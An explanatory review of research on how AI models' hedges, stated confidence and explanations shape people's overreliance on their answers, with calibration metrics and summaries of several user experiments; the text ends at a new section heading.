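# How AI models' statements about their own limits affect overreliance

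## What a model can say about its limits, and how reliance on it is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers, code or advice in ordinary language. They make mistakes, and because a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, people sometimes accept answers they should have rejected, which researchers call overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, cite a 2023 case from a federal court in New York in which lawyers filed a brief containing six court decisions that a language model had made up.

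Models also make statements about themselves, for example that they are unsure of an answer, cannot open a file or have finished a job. In this report, a "self-description" is anything a model says about its own certainty, abilities, limits or conduct. Self-descriptions matter for overreliance because users often ask about things they can't judge for themselves, and so have little else to go on.

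### Five kinds of self-description

- A hedge signals doubt about one particular answer, as in "I'm not sure, but the museum probably closes at five."
- A numerical confidence puts a figure on the doubt, as in "I am 80% sure." Researchers call this verbalized confidence, a term that also covers levels in words, such as "high" or "low".
- A claim about ability concerns what the model can do, for example "I can't read scanned pages" or "I can fix this bug." If the model gives a probability of success before it starts the task, that figure is its in-advance confidence.
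- A disclaimer is a general warning that the system can be wrong. It stays the same whether the answer above it is solid or a wild guess.
- A report after the fact describes what the model did: that it ran the tests, say, or that it guessed at a missing figure.

Each kind of statement needs a different check. An evaluator needs many answers to judge a numerical confidence, because one in five answers given at "80% sure" should be wrong. An evaluator can test a claim about ability by having the model attempt the task, and a report by comparing it with a log of the session. A disclaimer is true of every fallible system, so it can't help anyone identify which answer is wrong. Hedges are hard to score because someone must first decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

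A model can also abstain, declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) group hedging and refusing as behavioral signals of confidence, separate from verbalized confidence and from the probabilities that a model computes internally for each piece of text it writes. A model can do well on one signal and badly on another, and the user sees only the text. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), most evaluations have looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, so a good result for a model's stated percentages is weak evidence about its hedges.

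Users also respond differently to different signals. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from real chats. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher when a response contained a hedge or similar wording, and 83% higher when it contained a refusal. These are correlations, and refusals may just be more common in contentious conversations.

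### Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A user shows appropriate reliance by accepting correct outputs and rejecting or checking incorrect ones.

All three definitions concern what people do, whereas trust is something they feel or believe. It is roughly the expectation that somebody or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observation, because neither implies the other. It cites an older finding that people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI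 Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

The same gap appears with current AI systems. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning nobody else was there to ask. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. A hedge that makes users rate an assistant as less trustworthy may therefore not prevent any errors.

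### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the share of answers that turn out correct. Of all the answers the model gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups (bins) by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

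$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is the best possible score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that the result depends on the choice of bins. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time also scores zero, although its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to doubt.

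Discrimination is the ability of the confidence figures to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the number as a bet. Draw one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

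$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the order of the model's confidence figures, so inflating them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

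$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and a forecaster minimizes it on average only by stating the true probability, so developers also use it as a reward in training. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models. The best score was 0.103, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

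### One assistant, 100 answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and says it is "90% sure" of every answer. Its calibration error is 20 points, the gap between 90% and 70%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because giving every answer the same confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who trusts the 90% figure and accepts every answer will accept 30 wrong ones.

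Real models can behave much like this assistant. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models for their confidence on mathematics problems. Their stated confidence clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers, and fell below one half in fewer than 5% of responses.

Now suppose the assistant gives the same 100 answers but states 90% confidence on 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Both figures match the share of answers that are right, so the calibration error is zero. For the AUROC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs. Another 850 pairs are tied, and each counts as half, which adds 425. The AUROC is therefore 1,550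 / 2,100, or about 0.74.

A user who accepts only the answers marked 90% accepts 5 errors instead of 30, but also sets aside 25 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the user does with the 50 answers set aside. If the user can check them reliably, recovering the correct ones takes 50 checks. Discarding them all loses 25 correct answers along with 25 wrong ones, which makes sense if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. That is usually true for drug doses, but harder to argue for film recommendations.

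The table compares these two patterns with two others, all for the same 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the better 50, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 99% on the better 50, 80% on the rest | 19.5 points | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Correcting the stated confidence from 90% to 70% improves the Brier score by 0.04, and distinguishing the two groups improves it by another 0.04. The assistant in the last row has almost as large a calibration error as the one that always states 90%, but a user who has learned that its "80%" means a 50% chance of being right can sort the answers as well as with calibrated figures. A new user doesn't know this and will probably accept all 100 answers.

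### When a self-description helps

To help a user decide which answers to accept, a model's description of its own limits must first be accurate. Suppose the assistant in the example swapped its two labels, so that "90%" was on the group with 25 right answers. A user who followed the labels would accept 25 errors and set aside 45 correct answers, which is worse than picking 50 answers at random. Users have few places to check whether a model's confidence figures are accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

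The user must also take the statement to mean what the model's record supports. If the assistant wrote "probably" instead of "50%", a user who read that as 80% might accept both groups and end up with all 30 errors, even though the assistant had expressed doubt about the less reliable group. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to the probabilities that people on average read into them, using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". An individual reader may still interpret a hedge differently. Grammar may matter too, and an experiment with a medical search assistant compared "I'm not sure" with an impersonal version of the same doubt.

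Finally, the user must act on the statement. Someone who understands that an answer has only an even chance of being right can still accept it because they have no time or no other source, as the students did at two in the morning. In the example, that user again makes 30 errors. A disclaimer usually fails at an earlier step. Because it is the same for every answer, its AUROC is 0.5 by construction, and it can at most make a user more careful about all answers.

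### Why agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a user's final answer matches the AI's, but this also counts cases where the user would have reached the same answer alone. Suppose a user agrees with the AI on 80 of 100 questions but would have given the same answer without it on 60. The advice changed the user's answer on at most 20 of the 40 questions where the two would have differed, so reliance is at most 50%, rather than the 80% from the raw count.

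To measure reliance, experimenters often ask for the user's own answer first, then show the AI's advice and allow a revision. They can then report the switch fraction, which is how often users change their answer. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between them. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

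Schemmer and colleagues also consider who was right, and they count only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. If the user was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the original answer is underreliance. If the user was right and the advice wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. This definition of overreliance is narrower than the usual one. It excludes users who accept a wrong output that matches their own initial mistake, because the advice didn't change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the broad definition and ten the narrow one, so two experiments can report "overreliance" rates based on different events.

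Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by outcomes at all. The user who accepted the 50 answers marked 90% accepted 5 wrong ones, and these are overreliance by the outcome definition even though the user could see nothing that would have exposed them. Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that the human follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. They then split the user's loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. A user who accepted 50 of the 100 answers at random would accept as many as the user who went by the labels, but about 15 of them would be wrong instead of 5. That difference belongs entirely to the second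 part, which an accurate self-description might reduce.

Asking people for their own answer first also has a drawback, because hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in a long conversation, the model's influence spreads over many turns, and a user may keep part of a response and discard the rest. Records of real chats avoid the artificial setup but don't show what the user decided. Biswas and Lin label a user as accepting when the next message continues without a visible check or objection, so they also count a user who looked the claim up elsewhere before typing that message.

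## An experiment with a medical search assistant that said "I'm not sure"

A hedge prevents errors only if it changes which answers people accept. To test whether it does, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Most participants had help from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

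### Hedges placed at random

The researchers adapted questions from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, to make the answers harder to look up. In July 2023 they put the questions to Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and kept its replies. They then chose four questions that Copilot had answered correctly and four it had got wrong, so a participant who always agreed with the assistant would score 50%.

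Each participant joined one of four groups at random:

- 104 people saw the assistant's answers without any hedges.
- 92 people saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, for example "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- 94 people saw impersonal hedges on half of the answers, for example "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- 114 people saw no AI answers and did not know that the assistant existed.

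Everyone could also search the web or use any other source. In the two groups with hedges, the hedges were added to answers at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the reply, and the information and links after it stayed the same. Hedged replies therefore also lacked a one-word answer, which may explain a little of the effect.

### Agreement fell and accuracy rose

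The table shows the main results, estimated with the researchers' statistical models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw answers without hedges.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
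| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |

People without the assistant reached the same answer as Copilot 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw advice without hedges. The advice therefore raised agreement by about 22 points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by 6 points.

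Participants who had no AI were the most accurate. Seeing the assistant's answers without hedges lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and adding first-person hedges reduced that loss by almost 9 points. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which one participant called "very non-committal". But ratings of its ability and integrity barely differed between the groups, so the hedges reduced people's willingness to use it more than their belief in its competence.

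The assistant's presence had a far larger effect on checking than its wording did. Nearly everyone without it searched the web, compared with about a fifth of those who saw plain answers. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly from each other. Within the first-person group, though, people reported searching for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. These reports probably overstate how much people checked. In the raw data, participants clicked a link on about a third of the questions but said they had used the linked sources on about two thirds. Some may have read only the titles, and one person wrote that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough to assume the answer was right.

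### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and some right ones rejected

Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The figures below are the percentages of final answers that were correct.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
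|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got it wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. Participants who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. People without AI missed about 35% of the same questions, so the wrong answers added roughly 32 percentage points of error. When a wrong answer carried a first-person hedge, participants accepted it 48% of the time, about 13 points above the error rate without AI. The hedge removed more than half of the added error, but participants still did only about as well as chance on these questions.

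Hedges on correct answers led to some underreliance. In the first-person group, people rejected 7.8% of correct answers that had no hedge and 10.8% of those that had one. Impersonal hedges had a larger effect, raising the share from 5.2% to 16.9%.

### "I'm not sure" compared with "It's not clear"

The experiment gives little evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", even though only the first-person hedges changed agreement and accuracy significantly. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in intention to use the system. In the answer-by-answer results, agreement fell more with impersonal hedges. It dropped significantly in that group, from 84.7% on answers without a hedge to 70.9% on answers with one, while the fall from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group was not significant.

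One possible explanation is that reading "I'm not sure" a few times made people wary of the assistant as a whole, as a disclaimer is meant to do, while "It's not clear" affected only the answer it was attached to. When the assistant was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group showed no such improvement.

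Participants' explanations fit this account. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Wariness of the whole system would also explain why fewer people wanted to use it. But nobody tested this pattern statistically, and with about 90 people in each group it could be chance.

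*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says Kim and colleagues found that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The rise in accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% contradicts that, but the summary does fit the comparison between answers within each group. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on the rest. In the impersonal group, it was 70.3% and 69.4%, and neither difference was significant. Both results would make sense if first-person hedges made people more careful about every answer, because the group's accuracy could then rise without being noticeably higher on the hedged answers.

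### What random hedging can and cannot show

Random assignment determined which participants saw an answer with the hedge and which saw the same answer without it, so any consistent difference between them must come from the wording. Correlations from real chats, such as Biswas and Lin's, are weaker evidence because users may be reacting to the question rather than the hedge.

The same choice made the hedges uninformative. Their AUROC was 0.5, and a participant who knew this would have done well to ignore them. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to an assistant whose hedges track its errors. A rough estimate from the second table assumes that the assistant hedged on every wrong answer and no right ones, and that people reacted to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment. Accuracy would then be about 72% with first-person hedges and 71% with impersonal ones, roughly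 the same as with no AI. People who had learned that the hedges were reliable would probably react more strongly, but the experiment can't show how much because its hedges were random.

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges that did track the model's errors. Their 210 UK participants read records of a puzzle game played by a person and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The person described a piece, and the model chose one and placed it where the person couldn't see it. The model picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants took the person's role and said whether they would accept the move. The table compares three groups, who all read a precise description of the piece the model had placed.

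| Message | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% |

For the middle row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, which no real assistant could do. These hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points and of right moves by only 5. For the bottom row, they used the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, so the hedges were placed hardly better than at random. People became more cautious about right moves as well as wrong ones, and got no better at telling them apart. Participants were judging recordings, so the results reflect their intentions rather than choices in a live game.

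Ordinary hedges seem closer to the random kind. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models without asking how confident they were. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUROC of 0.56. The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing, so a model had to either ask for it or guess what the question was about. The models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, which was not a significant difference. Random hedges are therefore more realistic than they look, although these models hedged much less often than the assistant in the medical experiment.

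### Half the answers wrong, in 2023

Kim and colleagues picked their questions to get equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the 50% accuracy rate is not an estimate of how good Copilot was. It does affect whether hedging looks worthwhile. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $g$ the accuracy a hedge adds when the AI is wrong, and $c$ the accuracy it costs when the AI is right, then

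$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,g - a\,c$$

For first-person hedges, the second table gives $g = 8.4$ points and $c = 3.0$, ignoring any effect on answers without a hedge. When the assistant is right 50% of the time, a randomly placed hedge raises people's accuracy by 2.7 points. The hedge has no net effect when the assistant is right about 74% of the time, and it lowers people's accuracy by 1.9 points when the assistant is right 90% of the time. Impersonal hedges have no net effect at about 57% and lower accuracy by 9 points at 90%. Random hedging by an assistant that is usually right would therefore make people less accurate, so the case for hedges depends on how closely they coincide with errors.

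The same arithmetic applies to the finding that people did best without AI. Access to plain answers added 10.6 points when the assistant was right and took away 31.7 when it was wrong, so it would help overall if the assistant were right more than about 75% of the time. These calculations assume that people would react to a better assistant in the same way, but they might well trust it more.

The answers are also from 2023, when AI search was new. Assistants have improved much since then, and the public has had more time to learn that they make mistakes, so the error rate and people's reactions to a hedge may have changed.

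The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They lived in the United States, had completed at least 2,000 tasks and had an approval rating of 99% or more. The researchers excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished, using rules they had set in advance. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than the average person using a search engine. But they were answering someone else's questions in a single sitting of about 20 minutes. A person worried about their own symptoms might check answers more carefully, or might accept the first reassuring one.

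### Marking doubt on words, steps or whole answers

A single answer can contain several claims, some much shakier than others, and a hedge at the start doesn't tell the reader which to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed marking in an experiment modeled on the 2024 one. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree, and gave them eight hard medical questions with four right and four wrong answers. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone read the same text, and the four groups of 48 differed only in how the page displayed uncertainty:

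- The baseline group saw no uncertainty information.
- The output group saw one bar showing how uncertain the model had said it was about the whole answer.
- The relation group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- The token group saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had assigned the word a lower probability. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model writes.)

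Token marks increased agreement with the AI, from 67.4% in the baseline group to 73.0%. People who saw them accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% compared with 83%) and more of its wrong ones (57% compared with 52%). The other two displays did not change agreement significantly, though both made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and did not differ significantly between the groups.

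The probability of a word measures how predictable it was, and a model can write a false sentence in which every word is predictable. Such a sentence would have no red shading, which a reader may take as a sign that it is safe to trust. Villavicencio and colleagues likewise suggest that token marks gave "local reassurance". Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

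Relation marks made participants less likely to check outside sources. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link on a given question fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. The exact size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because another link-click percentage in the paper has a confidence interval that extends above 100%. People in this group also reported relying on the AI more often. The diagram may have felt like a check because it set out arguments on both sides, but the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages.

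These results conflict with the 2024 experiment less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues' hedges could only express doubt, whereas a display that rates every answer or word also expresses confidence, and the model's ratings were often too confident. Even plain hedges may cause a milder version of this problem, because when an assistant hedges on some answers, the rest can look more certain. In the puzzle study, people who saw only a description accepted 56% of a particular set of wrong moves. They accepted 62% of the same moves when the model had placed hedges elsewhere but not on these. That difference may be noise, and when the researchers placed the hedges themselves, people accepted the unmarked errors less often.

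People in the 2026 experiment were also more skeptical from the start. Those in the baseline group reported searching the web on roughly half of the questions, compared with 19.1% for Kim and colleagues' participants who saw plain answers. The search panel built into the 2026 page or the participants' education may explain part of the gap. However, more checking did not improve answers much. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

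### The same words in other settings

How people interpret a hedge also depends on how the assistant usually talks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a trivia game in which players saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", without the answer. Players could either rely on the agent or say they would look the answer up later. If they relied on it, they gained points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. Looking the answer up earned no points. The phrases came from nine language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

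In one version, 50 people played with two agents. Both used the same moderately confident phrases, but the rest of the time one sounded certain and the other doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% when the doubtful one did. They seem to have judged each phrase relative to how the agent usually spoke. Yet they rated the doubtful agent less competent, and only 39.8% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

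This matters for the medical experiment, where the assistant hedged on every second answer. If an assistant hedged on only one answer in ten, users might react more strongly to each hedge and think less badly of the assistant, but neither experiment tested this.

Players relied on low-confidence phrases more often for college mathematics (14.6% of the time) than for law (7.3%), perhaps because people expect computers to be good at calculation. Adding the greeting "I'm happy to help!" had a smaller effect, raising reliance by about 3 percentage points, although it contained no information about the answer.

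A much larger experiment found that labels, too, can sway people whether or not the answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Many screenshots included a label, percentage or other signal of high or low confidence that was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

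On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The label had a similar effect on ratings of correct and incorrect answers. Once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer made a significant difference to their trust. These effects are all small, and they concern what people thought of an answer rather than whether they acted on it.

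Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what a confidence figure means. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, and saw no need to check it again.

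## How sure users think a model is, compared with how sure it is

Many answers carry no hedge or confidence label at all. Readers still form an opinion of how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this opinion with the model's own internal estimate and measured two differences:

- The calibration gap is the amount by which the readers' calibration error exceeds the model's.
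- The discrimination gap is the amount by which the readers' AUROC falls short of the model's.

### Getting a probability from the model and from its readers

A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 100%. If the four letters had probabilities of 10%, 10%, 40% and 20%, the model's answer would be C and its internal confidence would be 50%.

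For trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini first wrote a short answer. The researchers then showed it the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two replies.

The researchers gave each answer back to the model and asked for an explanation that people could read. A total of 122 US adults, split into one group per model, each read 40 questions with these explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence figure.

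The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions, and the trivia questions came from TriviaQA. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high.

### Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 350 multiple-choice | 350 multiple-choice | 336 trivia |
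| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error, model | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error, readers | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| **Calibration gap** | 16.0 points | 13.7 points | 2.4 points |
| AUROC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| **Discrimination gap** | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

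The small calibration gap for GPT-4o-mini is a little misleading because the model's and the readers' errors were similar in size but partly opposite in direction. The model's internal confidence tended to be too low, while the readers' errors included much more overconfidence.

The choice of questions for the experiment may explain some of the readers' overconfidence. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 51% of the full set and 50% of the selected questions right.

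The researchers' prompt gave the model an answer and asked it to explain that answer, so the text contained little sign of doubt for readers to heed. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, Steyvers described the problem as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know."

All three models date from 2022 to 2024. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that newer models are still overconfident on average in the confidence they state. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that two of their 15 models had better Brier scores than a human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

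### Longer explanations made readers more confident

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations shown to another 179 people. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The model had chosen its answer beforehand, so the extra text could not make the answer more accurate. It also didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favored no difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign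 of quality.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 participants predicted how models would answer follow-up questions. When participants had the models' explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The content of an explanation may also matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. The problems came with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy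 figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only the two-sided version increased acceptance of right answers while clearly reducing acceptance of wrong ones. The figures don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces are also persuasive without being informative. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and the group that saw it had the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as the group that saw two-sided arguments. With 25 people in each group, several of these differences could be due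 to chance.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the models sounded. The researchers told them to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. As intended, readers gave lower estimates when the explanations sounded less sure.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the model's wording followed its internal confidence. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the ratings where the wording already matched the confidence level. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" wording where internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" wording where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" wording where it was above 75%.

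| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' calibration error, original wording | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Readers' calibration error, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Readers' AUROC, original wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers' AUROC, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o-mini. It also closed about 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o-mini, it brought readers' calibration error slightly below the model's own.

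These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' calibration error was 20.3 points and their AUROC was 0.65, both still better than with the original wording. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar to those of the main experiment.

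No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants had no reason to learn to treat "I am not sure" as a sign of low confidence.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice part, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was about the same as the model's (51% compared with GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% compared with PaLM 2's 47%). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

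Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because people who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web for it, but participants in this study had only their own knowledge of subjects such as high-school physics.

### Few people notice when a confidence figure is wrong

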